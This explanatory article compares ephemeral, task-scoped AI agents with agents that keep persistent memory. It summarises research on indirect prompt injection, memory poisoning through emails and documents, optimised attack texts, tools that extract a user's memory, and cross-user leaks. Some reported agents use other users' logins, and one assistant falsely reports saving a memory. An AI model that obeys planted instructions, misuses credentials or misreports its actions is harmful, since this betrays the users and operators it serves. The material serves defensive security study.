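# Ephemeral task-scoped AI agents and the risks of persistent state

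## What an ephemeral, task-scoped agent is

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act. It can read a mailbox, query a database, run code or send a message, and it chooses each step based on the results of the last. An ephemeral, task-scoped agent is one that an organisation creates for a single task, gives only the data and permissions the task needs, and destroys when the task ends. A persistent assistant, by contrast, runs for months, keeps notes about its user and holds passwords that work even when it has no task.

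The word "agent" has no settled meaning in the industry, but some writers now define agents as short-lived. *The Agent Access Model* (Silverlock, 2026), published by the network and security company Cloudflare, defines an agent as "one task-scoped run". Under this definition, the same software working on another task, or on the next day's schedule, is a new run. Silverlock calls the long-lived system that handles many runs an "agent service".

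The idea is older than today's agents. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, whereas most earlier studies had pictured a single mind with goals. LessWrong, a forum for writing on AI and rationality, defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

### The parts of an agent

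A company might use an agent to read its finance mailbox, enter suppliers' bills in its accounting system and send invoices to customers.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn input text into output text. Handling an invoice does not change them. An agent instance is one run of the model with its own context, tools and permissions. The company may have forty instances working on forty invoices at once, all sharing the same weights. Each instance has its own context window, which holds the text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the email it has opened and the results of its earlier steps. That text disappears when the instance ends unless something saves it.

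The model only produces text, and the harness is the ordinary software around it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the harness gives the model a prompt, executes the action the model chooses, returns the result and repeats. The paper's definition of the harness excludes the model's weights and the system the agent works on, which here would be the accounting system. The harness's contribution is easy to underrate. In a test of mobile programming tasks cited in the paper, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another.

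Tools are the functions the harness offers the model, such as "open this message" or "add a ledger entry". The agent runs any code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Credentials are the keys and tokens the mail server and the accounting system accept as proof of permission. The agent doesn't need to be able to read them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design in which a separate proxy fetches the credentials from a vault and calls the service on the agent's behalf.

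Persistent memory, the one optional part, is a store that one session writes to and later sessions read back into their context. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple version, a directory that persists between sessions and in which the model can create, read, update and delete files.

### Prompt injection

Suppose an agent reads an email about a late payment that includes a line claiming the finance director wants a copy of every outgoing invoice sent to a certain outside address. The model receives this line as text, just as it receives its real instructions, and it may comply. This is called prompt injection, where an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) attributes the weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. It calls an injection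 direct when the user types it and indirect when it is in a web page, a document or a tool's output. The invoice email is an indirect injection, so the attacker needs only the company's email address and not access to its systems.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) uses almost the same email to show why memory matters. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the line as a user preference and apply it to all future invoices, long after the email has left its context. Memory poisoning means getting false or malicious content into persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. Yang and colleagues found that all five memory systems they tested were vulnerable to it.

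The harm from the single leak depends on what the instance could reach. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for the harm that is still possible with all enforced controls in place. An invoice agent that can write only to addresses already in the customer file has a small blast radius, whatever the model attempts in response to the email.

### One instance from start to finish

At 9:14 a supplier's bill reaches the mailbox and triggers the dispatcher, the component that creates an agent instance, sets its task and permissions, and ends it. The dispatcher works from a template, approved earlier by someone in finance, that lets the agent read this message, read the matching purchase order, and write one ledger entry. It also obtains a task-scoped credential, a token that permits only what one task needs and expires no later than the task. Silverlock's worked example is a nightly job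 that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. Its limits, including a ten-minute maximum, are in place before any of the agent's logic runs.

Provisioning gives the instance a computer to run on. On AgentCore, the agent-hosting service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, each session runs in its own microVM, a small virtual machine with separate processor, memory and file system. According to AWS's *microVMs*, the newer version of the service prepares an environment once, takes a snapshot and restores it for each new instance, so every instance starts with whatever the snapshot contained. Some designs delay provisioning until after the work has begun. Anthropic changed its service to start a container (a lighter kind of isolated environment) only when the model makes a call that needs one, and the median wait for the first piece of output fell by roughly 60%.

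The agent then receives its inputs, such as the task description, the email and the purchase order. Old material can also enter here, as a saved note or a file from an earlier run, so Silverlock calls for a policy check on restored memory and transferred inputs before the tools and credentials are activated.

The model then reads the bill, requests the purchase order, compares the amounts and sends the harness a request to write the entry. Delivery happens when the result leaves the instance, here as a line in the accounting system and perhaps a short message to the finance team. The result is then a persistent carrier, meaning anything that outlives an instance and that another instance may later read.

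Teardown means revoking the agent's credentials, ending the instance and deleting its sandbox. Revoking the credentials first makes sense because a sandbox that is slow to shut down can then do little. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) proposes to make revocation automatic by attaching permissions to the user's task instead of to the agent. In its example, an agent registering for an app cannot send email because no rule for that task allows it, and the task's rules lapse when the registration is complete. To delete the sandbox, AWS terminates the whole microVM and sanitises its memory.

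The log is kept after the instance ends, because someone may need to find out three weeks later why a supplier was paid twice. Silverlock wants the log to come from the harness and the network controls, because an attacker who can influence the model's actions can also influence its account of them. AWS's *Session management* gives a 30-day retention period for session data from AgentCore's tools, although the microVM that produced the data is gone when the session completes.

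### Four lifetimes

"The agent is gone" can therefore refer to four different endings.

| What ends | What ends it | An actual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The instance stops, or the harness trims or summarises the text | The size of the context window |
| Sandbox | Teardown or a time limit | 15 minutes idle or 8 hours in all (AWS) |
| Credential | Expiry or revocation | Ten minutes, in the reconciliation example (Silverlock) |
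| Record | The retention period runs out | 30 days (AWS) |

Mismatched lifetimes cause much of the trouble. Companies designed long-lived keys for long-lived programs such as payroll. Silverlock points out that when they give such a key to an agent that runs for minutes, the key outlives the work and remains in memory, logs or environment variables, where someone else can use it. An agent instance that processed invoices in March may have left behind a working key to the accounting system that a thief finds in December.

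An agent's context and its sandbox can also have separate lifetimes. Anthropic at first put the harness, the log and the sandbox in one container, and Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* reports that when the container died, the run was lost. After Anthropic separated the three, the harness could treat a dead container as an ordinary tool error, and the model could request a new one. If the harness crashed, a new one could fetch the log and resume from the last event. This helps with long jobs, but it also means that the log can be used to restore the context. A company that keeps full logs but says its agents forget everything is promising not to give those logs to the next instance, since it hasn't deleted them.

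The word "session" obscures these differences because sources use it differently. For Anthropic it is the log of everything that happened, and for Yang and colleagues it is the execution of one task. AWS uses it in two ways. In *microVMs*, the session terminates along with its machine, but in *Use isolated sessions for agents*, it only stops, keeps the same valid identifier, and resumes on a new machine at the next request. A buyer who reads that "each session is ephemeral" should ask which meaning the seller intends.

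### "Ephemeral" and its neighbours

An ephemeral agent keeps state while it works and loses it when the task ends. The invoice instance, for example, still has the purchase order from its second step when it reaches its fifth. A stateless program keeps nothing between one call and the next. The bare model is stateless, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the harness as what turns a stateless text-completion engine into a stateful agent. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) likens the ephemeral arrangement to a serverless function, a piece of code that a cloud provider starts on request and stops afterwards. The agent starts and stops in a similar way, but while running it may need many calls that build on one another in the same environment.

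"Sandboxed" describes what the agent's code can reach. It doesn't specify how long the agent runs, which could be a year, or what it may do inside the sandbox. Gertler and colleagues treat sandboxing and permissions separately because either can fail while the other works. A correctly isolated process can still carry out an unauthorised destructive operation in its own workspace, such as deleting the company's only copy of its ledger if it is stored there. A cautious approval policy, in turn, cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

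AWS uses "isolation" to mean separating sessions so that one user's agent cannot read another user's data. Isolation mostly concerns agents running at the same time, whereas ephemerality concerns agents running at different times. Two invoice instances that shared a machine all morning and were both deleted at noon would be ephemeral but badly isolated.

Being ephemeral and being task-scoped are also independent properties. A permanent invoice service could obtain a new, narrow credential for each bill and still keep data from every bill it has processed. An instance that exists for only four minutes could hold an administrator's key the whole time. A short lifetime doesn't make an agent ephemeral either. If an assistant restarts every hour and reloads its notes, each instance is short-lived, but the assistant isn't ephemeral in any useful sense.

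### The same idea in symbols

Yang and colleagues give a compact notation for what memory carries forward. Sessions run in order, one task each. Let $\tau_t$ stand for everything in session $t$: the request, the agent's actions, the results it observed and its final reply. Memory starts empty, $M_0 = \emptyset$, and after each session the memory system updates it:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

$U$ stands for whatever the system does at that point, such as extracting facts, merging notes or linking entries. Before session $t$ begins, the system looks up what seems relevant to the new request $x_t$:

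$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $\rho$ is the search method, and the system puts its result $c_t$ together with the request in a fresh context window.

Expanding the first equation shows that $M_1$ depends on $\tau_1$, $M_2$ on $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, and so on. The malicious email is part of $\tau_1$, so it can affect $c_t$ in any later session, although $U$ may drop it or $\rho$ may never select it. A fully ephemeral design prevents this by keeping $M_t = \emptyset$ for every $t$. Then $c_t$ is empty too, and the instance starts with its request and nothing from its predecessors' memory.

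The notation covers only memory. The outside world has its own state, and Yang and colleagues carry it forward from task to task separately from memory. If Monday's instance files a forged bill in the accounting system, Tuesday's instance will find it there even if $M_t$ is empty.

### Hard cases

The definition sets no maximum time for a task. An agent checking three years of invoices for an audit might run for a week, and it is still ephemeral if the audit has an end and the agent's context, sandbox and credential end with it. InfoQ (2026) describes an AgentCore hosting option with sessions of up to fourteen days, for work that needs more than eight hours of continuous running. But a week-long run loses much of the benefit of being ephemeral, because during that week the agent is hard to distinguish from one with memory. Its work will probably not fit in one context window, so the harness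 has to summarise old text or move it to files, and a malicious line from Monday can survive in Thursday's summary.

"Watch the mailbox" is different because it never ends. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes agents that do this kind of work in an infinite loop, waiting for events. The company can get the same service from ephemeral instances by having the dispatcher wait and start one instance per message, but this is less convenient. Frontier Model Forum calls granting permissions per task and revoking them immediately afterwards promising, but warns that this fits poorly with recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from an inbox, which are a main reason people want agents.

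Whether a sandbox that can pause and resume counts as ephemeral depends on what it keeps and which task uses it next. On AgentCore, an idle session keeps its microVM and its context for fifteen minutes by default. AWS then terminates the machine, and the next request under the same identifier gets a new one. If the customer has switched on session storage, however, a directory of files carries over to the new machine. An agent that uses those files to finish the same invoice is continuing a paused task, but if the company's software reuses the identifier for the next supplier's invoice, the directory has become persistent memory. AWS leaves the customer to keep track of this, and the service does not enforce which user belongs to which session.

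The hardest case is an instance that reads its predecessor's notes. Long projects are difficult, Anthropic said in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, because each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". Its solution for programming work was to have one agent set up the environment and later agents make progress in steps, each leaving material for the next. This hand-off may consist of notes, code or a summary. Each instance can have its own sandbox and expiring credential, and can meet the definition on its own, but the chain as a whole has a memory, because the notes are $M_t$ whether they are stored in a database or a text file. If the first invoice instance writes "the director wants copies sent to this address" in its notes, the second reads that sentence without seeing the suspicious email it came from.

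## How persistent memory prolongs an attack

Persistent memory can keep a malicious instruction working even after the company has deleted the email that carried it. The attack can fail at any of several steps between the email's arrival and a misdirected invoice weeks later.

### From the inbox to a later session

In the earlier example of the email with the line about the finance director, the instance that opens the email may obey the line immediately, or ignore it and finish its work correctly. Either way, the line can still get into memory.

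*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the email can get content into an agent's memory. First, it may include a request to remember something. Second, it may contain only a false statement about company practice, which the agent saves because its standing instructions tell it to keep whatever seems useful. Third, many harnesses have the model write a summary when the context window fills up or the session ends. An attacker can repeat a claim so that it looks important, and can make the email long enough to trigger the summary. Fourth, some agents turn a finished task into a saved procedure. If the instance sent the extra copy while doing the task, sending it becomes a step in the procedure. The step causes no error, so each later run counts as evidence that the procedure works.

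Dash and colleagues measured these routes by running 3,240 test cases on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. The malicious content reached memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. The gap was widest for false statements that contained no command, which reached memory in 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely, and it condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, which a hostile document can easily make happen.

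Filters that screen incoming text for prompt injection stop only some of these attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable wording or repetition, but 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work.

Once the instruction is in memory, the memory system may keep it word for word, shorten it or merge it with other notes. Rewriting sometimes destroys the instruction, but can also make it more convincing by removing the suspicious email around it. According to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from.

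A later session then has to retrieve the entry. Hermes puts a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the prompt always includes the entry. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. On Hermes, 65% of the malicious entries that reached memory influenced a follow-up session, compared with 17% on OpenClaw.

These later stages can matter more than whether the attack writes to memory. One type of attack takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary word of agreement. It reached memory at similar rates on the two agents, 68% on OpenClaw and 76% on Hermes. But multiplying those rates by the share of entries that changed a later session gives an overall success rate of about 9% on OpenClaw and about 70% on Hermes. Both figures are for a single model, and the follow-up requests were always related to the subject of the poisoned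 entry, so the attack would probably succeed less often on an agent with more varied work.

### How MemoryDojo follows the poison

Some published attacks on memory would be hard to carry out. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) note in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that an earlier attack on web-browsing agents worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. In MemoryDojo, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the attacker is limited to inserting the poison once, at the end of one tool result.

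The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each of which is a series of tasks for an agent. Each task runs in its own session with a fresh context window. The tasks belong to four domains: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In 93 trajectories all the tasks are from one domain, and in 31 they are from a mix of domains. The other 31 repeat the mixed tasks with an agent whose memory already holds an average of about 48 sessions of harmless conversations. Each domain has its own attack goal, such as sending a particular email, transferring $10 to a particular account or recommending a particular hotel.

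Yang and colleagues ran these trajectories with five open-source memory systems. A-MEM stores notes and links them to one another. Graphiti builds a graph of people, things and the relations between them. Letta has several tiers of memory, including a small core that it supplies in every session. Mem0 extracts short facts, and Memora stores facts with links back to the episodes they came from.

The insertion rate is the share of runs in which at least a fragment of the poison is in memory after the poisoned session. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which the memory system returns some of it. For later behaviour, let $z_{j,t}$ be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal in session $t$ of run $j$, and 0 otherwise. Run $j$ has $T_j$ sessions and the poison arrives in session $t_{0,j}$. The task-level reach is then

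$$\mathrm{BRT} = \frac{\sum_j \sum_{t > t_{0,j}} z_{j,t}}{\sum_j (T_j - t_{0,j})}$$

or, in words, the share of all later tasks on which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The run-level reach is the share of runs in which this happens at least once. Both leave out the poisoned session itself, so they count only harm that travelled through memory.

In the published results, the task-level reach equals the rate at which agents retrieve poison multiplied by the rate at which they act on it once retrieved. For example, A-MEM's reach is 89.8% × 23.4% = 21.0%. The two rates show whether each system resists the attack when the agent retrieves the poison or when it acts on it.

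### Results for the five systems

Yang and colleagues tested plain attack texts and then optimised ones. A second model optimised the texts by revising their wording over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and reports of where earlier versions had failed. The revisions took place on separate practice tasks. The table gives the single-domain results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in per cent, with plain text before the arrow and optimised text after it.

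| System | Insertion | Retrieval | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 → 97.9 | 89.8 → 93.4 | 21.0 → 44.0 | 45.7 → 71.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 → 100 | 33.4 → 30.6 | 7.8 → 9.3 | 24.7 → 30.1 |
| Letta | 98.9 → 95.7 | 64.9 → 72.2 | 15.3 → 46.3 | 16.7 → 50.5 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 → 77.4 | 56.7 → 71.7 | 7.9 → 21.0 | 14.5 → 39.8 |
| Memora | 97.9 → 98.9 | 86.2 → 92.8 | 20.4 → 29.8 | 38.7 → 66.7 |

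Four of the five systems stored the plain text almost every time, yet their later behaviour differed widely. Graphiti did well because of what its search returns. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had saved the poison exactly, but the search returned only facts about relations and left the poison out. In Memora, by contrast, a search could return a harmless fact, follow its link to the episode behind it, and bring the poison into the context. Mem0 was the only system to lose much of the poison when saving it, probably because extracting facts from a session discards some of its detail.

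The two measures of reach also show different patterns of harm. With the plain text, Letta's agents misbehaved in 17% of runs and on 15% of all later tasks, which suggests that an affected agent misbehaved on almost every later task. A-MEM's agents misbehaved in 46% of runs but on only 21% of tasks, so the harm was more widespread but more intermittent.

Optimising the text increased the attack's task-level reach on every system, by between 1.5 and 31 percentage points. Most of the increase on Letta came from the last stage, where the share of retrieved poison that the agent acted on rose from 24% to 64%. The optimised texts sometimes triggered the attack less often in the poisoned session itself. On Mem0, the agent carried out the attack in that session in 21% of runs with the plain text and 10% with the optimised one, while the reach into later tasks nearly tripled. A company that monitored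 only the session in which its agent read the email would therefore have judged the optimised attack milder.

The optimised texts suit an attacker who knows which memory system the victim uses, even if the attacker does not know the model. When Yang and colleagues reused the texts on three other models, A-MEM and Memora remained among the more exposed systems. Graphiti had the lowest reach with all four models. Agents did not always act on the poison they retrieved. With GLM-5.3 Flash, Letta returned the poison in every later session, but the agent acted on it in 15% of them.

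### Persistence and propagation

The poison can reach a later session in two ways. Yang and colleagues call it persistence when the session retrieves an entry that the memory system wrote or changed right after the poisoned session. Propagation means that a later session has put the poison into a new entry or a previously harmless one.

Suppose the invoice agent stores the false preference in session 5 and obeys it in session 9. The record of session 9 now shows an invoice going to the outside address, and the memory system may save this as an example of how the company sends invoices. If someone deletes the note from session 5, the example from session 9 remains. The example also looks more trustworthy than the note because it describes something the agent did. Yang and colleagues kept retrieved memories out of the material for new entries, so the new copies came from the agent's own work,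 not from the system resaving old notes.

All five systems showed both effects. With the plain text on A-MEM, 60% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned entries retrieved only original ones, 8% only newer ones, and 32% both. The optimised text raised the share that retrieved any newer entries from 40% to 63% on A-MEM and from 23% to 54% on Letta. Deleting the original entry late in such a run would leave many sessions exposed.

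### Other work, elapsed time and a full memory

A poisoned entry does less harm when the agent's later work has little to do with it. In the mixed trajectories, Letta's agents carried out the attack on 38% of later tasks in the targeted domain and 6% of those in other domains. Graphiti's agents never carried it out in other domains, and agents using the other three systems did so on about 3% of tasks there.

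In four of the systems, the attack affected a smaller share of tasks more than thirty sessions after the poisoning than in the first ten. In Letta, the share stayed at around 15% throughout, which is consistent with Letta supplying core memory in every session.

A memory already full of harmless material gave considerable protection. In the trajectories that began with a long conversation history, the share of later tasks affected was 5.3% for Memora, 4.7% for A-MEM, 2.6% for Mem0, 1.5% for Graphiti and zero for Letta. The systems still stored the poison about as often, but it had to compete with other entries for retrieval. Even so, 45% of the Memora runs included at least one bad session, which may be enough to cause harm when the agent handles invoices. The poison also made agents using A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 worse at answering questions about the earlier conversations.

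### Sleeper memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The attacks in MemoryDojo often took effect in the session where the agent read them. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks designed to lie dormant. The user gives an assistant a document that makes it save a false memory about the user, such as which brand they prefer or where they always want files sent. The false memory has no effect until a later conversation touches on its subject. The attacker has no access to the memory or to that conversation, and uses one template for many documents and false memories.

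Pulipaka and colleagues tested 700 pairs of documents and false memories on six models. In 500 pairs, the memory would affect what the assistant told the user, and in 200 it would affect actions such as handling files. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the false memories that would affect conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro 88.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64.2%. For those that would affect actions, the rates were 91.5%, 67% and 6.5%, in the same order. A simpler attack from earlier work, which hid the false memory in an invented customer review, succeeded with GPT-5.5 less than 5% of the time and never with Claude, so much of the danger comes from how refined the template is.

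The software around the model also affected how many false memories it saved. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it with instructions and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. Most models also saved fewer when a separate program decided what to remember, because the attack then had to get past two components.

The next tests measured how often later conversations retrieved the false memories. When a language model selected the relevant memories, it chose the false one for 90% to 98% of requests on a related subject and 3% to 18% of unrelated requests. Search by similarity of meaning was much less selective for memories about actions. Such a search returns its closest matches however poor they are, and with a limit of five results it returned the false memory for at least 98% of unrelated requests.

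Once a false memory about an action was in the context, agents followed it in 60% to 89% of related tasks, depending on the model. Those rates exclude attacks that failed earlier. With those failures included, the full attack chain succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and 3% to 66% of related agent tasks. With the same method of selection, it succeeded for at most 5% of unrelated requests.

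Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of the live websites. The attacks planted the false memory 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 times in Claude and 16 times in Gemini. In some of the Gemini failures, the assistant reported that it had saved a memory when none was visible. Pulipaka and colleagues chose attacks that had already worked on the same models in the laboratory, so the results don't indicate how often a random attack would succeed. They show that the commercial products could store such memories in ordinary use.

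### OpenClaw and Claude Code

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, attacked two agents that people run on their own computers, OpenClaw and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. They ran both with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the Claude Code results apply to its harness, not to Anthropic's models. In the attack, the user gave the agent a document and asked an innocent question about it. The document contained a hidden rule for some future task, such as inviting an extra person to every new calendar event. The user then asked for that task in a new session, and Huang and colleagues checked whether private information leaked.

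They report two main rates. The injection success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent writes the rule into persistent memory. The cross-session attack success rate is the share of tests in a new session in which a stored rule takes effect and causes a leak. OpenClaw averaged 73.7% on the first and 55.5% on the second, while Claude Code averaged 66.9% and 81.7%. Because the cross-session tests start with a rule already in memory, the chance that a given document will lead to a leak is roughly the product of the two rates, 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code, provided the stored rules in those tests were typical of the ones the agents had saved.

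The user would have had little reason for suspicion, because the agents answered at least 80% of the innocent questions correctly in every combination of agent and model. When Claude Code ran on Qwen3-Max, it leaked information in the original session in only 6% of trials, but a stored rule caused a leak in a new session in 70%.

When agents completed five harmless tasks between the poisoning and the trigger, the attack's success rate fell in all eight combinations of agent and task that Huang and colleagues tested, though often only slightly. It fell from 97% to 93% for calendar events on Claude Code and from 37% to 10% for emails on OpenClaw. Five tasks is a short interval for an agent that handles invoices every day, and the experiment can't show whether the decline would continue.

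Huang and colleagues tested a defence against the calendar attack only. They placed a reminder before and after each user request. It told the agent not to save rules from outside material without the user's confirmation, and to ask before doing anything that might disclose information because of a specific rule. The reminder nearly stopped the agent from saving rules from PDFs and images. On Claude Code, the injection rate for PDFs fell from 83% to 7%. For plain text it fell only from 97% to 84%, possibly because pasted text goes straight into the agent's context, whereas a PDF passes through a tool that is more likely to mark its content as untrusted.

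The reminder had almost no effect on rules already in memory. The cross-session rate stayed at 96.7% on Claude Code and went from 97.8% to 96.7% on OpenClaw, probably because the stored rule no longer looks like outside material. When the agent first reads the document, it can recognise the rule as a stranger's. In the later session, it finds the rule in its own memory, worded as the user's wish, and the user has just asked for a calendar event. The half of the reminder that required confirmation should still have applied, but the agent would have had to recognise an extra invitation as a disclosure. Defences for an agent that keeps its memory therefore need to record where each entry came from or check entries before the agent uses them.

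### An illustrative calculation

This example uses invented numbers to show how the stages combine. An invoice agent works through 100 sessions and reads one malicious email in session 5. It has a 0.2 probability of obeying the email when it reads it and a 0.6 probability of storing the instruction. If it stores the instruction, it obeys it in 10% of the later sessions.

Without memory, the expected number of bad sessions is 0.2. With memory, there are 95 further sessions in which the stored instruction can act:

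$$0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 95 = 5.9$$

Memory makes the expected harm almost thirty times as large, even though the agent is no more likely to be fooled by the email when it reads it. The stored instruction adds an expected 0.06 bad sessions for every session that follows, so after four sessions its expected harm exceeds that of the first reading. If someone finds and removes it after ten sessions, the expected total is 0.8 bad sessions.

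The invented rates are close to the measured ones. In the poisoned session, the agents tested by Yang and colleagues obeyed the plain attack texts in 21% to 25% of runs. The rate of 0.06 per later session corresponds to their task-level reach, which was 8% to 21% when memory started empty and 0% to 5% when it was already full. The calculation simplifies by assuming that the risk stays constant. In most of the systems they tested, the risk falls with time, and propagation can raise it again.

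Now give the company ephemeral instances with no memory, but leave the bad email in the inbox. Thirty of the instances search the mailbox for a supplier's correspondence and read the email again, each with the same probability of obeying:

$$30 \times 0.2 = 6$$

Resetting the agent doesn't help if the source of the attack, such as a malicious email, remains, because each new instance reads it for the first time. The expected harm is then practically the same as with persistent memory.

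The two cases differ in how the harm is distributed. With memory, there is a 40% chance that the agent never stores the instruction, in which case all later sessions are clean. If the agent does store it, the company should expect about ten bad sessions. When thirty ephemeral instances each read the email separately, the chance that all of them resist is 0.8 to the power of 30, or about one in 800. The company with ephemeral instances is therefore almost certain to have some bad sessions, but it can stop them by removing the email. The company with memory must also find every memory entry derived from the email.

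To remove the email, someone has to know that it is malicious, and agents often don't report this. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 42% of the cases where it did not save a false conversational memory. GPT-5.5 openly refused in 0.4% of such cases and nearly always carried on with the user's task instead. An invoice instance that carries on in this way protects its own session but ends without warning anyone, and the email is still in the mailbox when the next instance searches it.

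The company can also narrow the scope of each task so that fewer instances read the email. If the dispatcher lets each instance open only the message that triggered it, one instance reads the bad email and the expected harm returns to 0.2.

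## What builds up in memory without an attacker

An agent that keeps its memory between tasks will change as it works, even if nobody sends the company a malicious email. It collects private details and rules that were right for one job but wrong for the next. Its record of past conduct can also pull it away from its assigned goal. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, that designers usually judge an agent's safety one task at a time. If the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised, they consider the agent to be behaving well. That reasoning depends on the agent resetting between tasks.

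### One user's details in another user's task

Suppose the purchasing and payroll departments share one invoice agent, which saves its notes for both in a single store. When purchasing makes a request, the closest match in the store may be a note about payroll. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between users to this kind of pooled search. Separating the stores, filtering entries by owner, or checking ownership after the search could block the leak.

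In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put all 763 logins from the users' histories in one shared store. In their main set-up, searching the store returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that tasks required. Across 54 ways of building and searching the store, the rate ranged from 29% to nearly 100%, and only separating the store by user brought it to zero.

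The agents seldom used these logins. DeepSeek Flash acted in someone else's account in none of 60 runs when the notes read like accounts of earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the login as a fact about the current user. In a test that made the mistake easier, So and colleagues replaced the user's own login for one app with another user's valid login and left out the owner's name. All seven models they tested used the wrong login, in 80% to 94% of runs. Agents without memory never acted in another user's account in 500 runs.

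So and colleagues divide the chance of harm into three factors:

$$\Pr[S] = \Pr[E] \times \Pr[B \mid E] \times \Pr[S \mid B]$$

$E$ means that another user's login reaches the prompt, $B$ means that the agent uses it, and $S$ means that the other user's account changes. For DeepSeek Flash in the harder test, the probability of $E$ was 1, of $B$ given $E$ was 31/35, and of $S$ given both was 10/31, so the chance of a changed account was 10/35, or 29%. This figure understates the harm because it excludes cases where the agent reads another user's mail without changing the account.

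The middle factor depends heavily on how the memory is worded. Naming the owner in each note, and changing nothing else, cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. A wrong name brought much of the misuse back, so the name has to come from the login system rather than the model's guess. A company that checks only whether tasks succeed could easily miss the problem. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official check while using another user's account, and in one it bought the requested earbuds with that user's saved card.

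Much office information is private only from certain people. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) built 265 workplace scenarios and labelled each fact by whether the task needs it and which colleagues may know it. For example, a scheduling agent may need to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. The researchers gave each employee an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol. Without memory, 14.9% to 28.0% of restricted facts reached a colleague who should not have had them, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. When each agent had its own memory store and access to a shared one, the range was 35.6% to 50.0%. The agents exchanged fewer messages because they could look things up, so the leaks moved from messages into memory.

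In these figures, a fact counts as leaked once it is in a store that the wrong colleague's agent can read, even if that agent never uses it. The memory lasted for only one run, so deleting the agents at the end of the task would not have prevented these leaks, though it would have kept the facts out of later work.

A leak doesn't require a second user either, because a detail a user gives for one task can turn up in another where it doesn't belong. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CIMemories* with invented profiles of more than 100 personal details each. Leading models at the time revealed up to 69% of the details in the wrong context. *It Takes Two* (2026) used the same benchmark to track leaks as tasks accumulate. The small model Qwen3-4B had leaked about 26% of the details after 48 tasks, while a version trained to judge context stayed below 5%. Some of the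 rise occurs because the measure counts leaks cumulatively, but a company's exposure also accumulates this way.

Sometimes the stored material doesn't look private. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred settings for crystallography experiments. If a colleague asks what the group is working on, a summary of those settings could reveal an unpublished project.

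### Extracting a user's memory through a tool

An attacker can also target what ordinary use has stored. *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attack on agents whose memory is isolated by user, meaning the service ties each store to an identifier and no other user can search it. The attacker publishes a useful tool, such as one that reports the weather, and waits for a victim's agent to call it.

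The attack exploits agents that automatically search their memory for entries related to each tool result. The tool's first reply contains only a command to call the tool again and include the whole conversation. Its later replies contain only search phrases, which the attacker chooses to reach parts of the memory not yet retrieved. Each phrase brings more records into the context, and the agent sends them to the attacker in its next call. Earlier methods put the command and the phrase in the same reply, so the command distorted the search and the agent kept retrieving the same records.

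Gao and colleagues filled a test agent's memory with 200 records from a medical dataset and made 200 requests that called the malicious tool. The attacker obtained 80.0% of the records with GPT-5-mini, 75.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.0% with a DeepSeek model. The best earlier method obtained 30% with GPT-5-mini. When only 20 requests called the tool, the attack still obtained 47.0%, helped by instructions it left in the agent's memory to restart itself. With GPT-5-mini, users received a proper answer to 61.5% of the requests in the main test, so many of them would have seen that something had gone wrong.

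Isolation failed because the victim's own agent searched the victim's store, as it had permission to do, and passed on the results. The attacker never had to search another user's memory. Starting a new session would not clear the long-term store. If the company's invoice agent kept no such store, the same tool could still take the bill and purchase order the current instance was working on, but not a year's worth of them.

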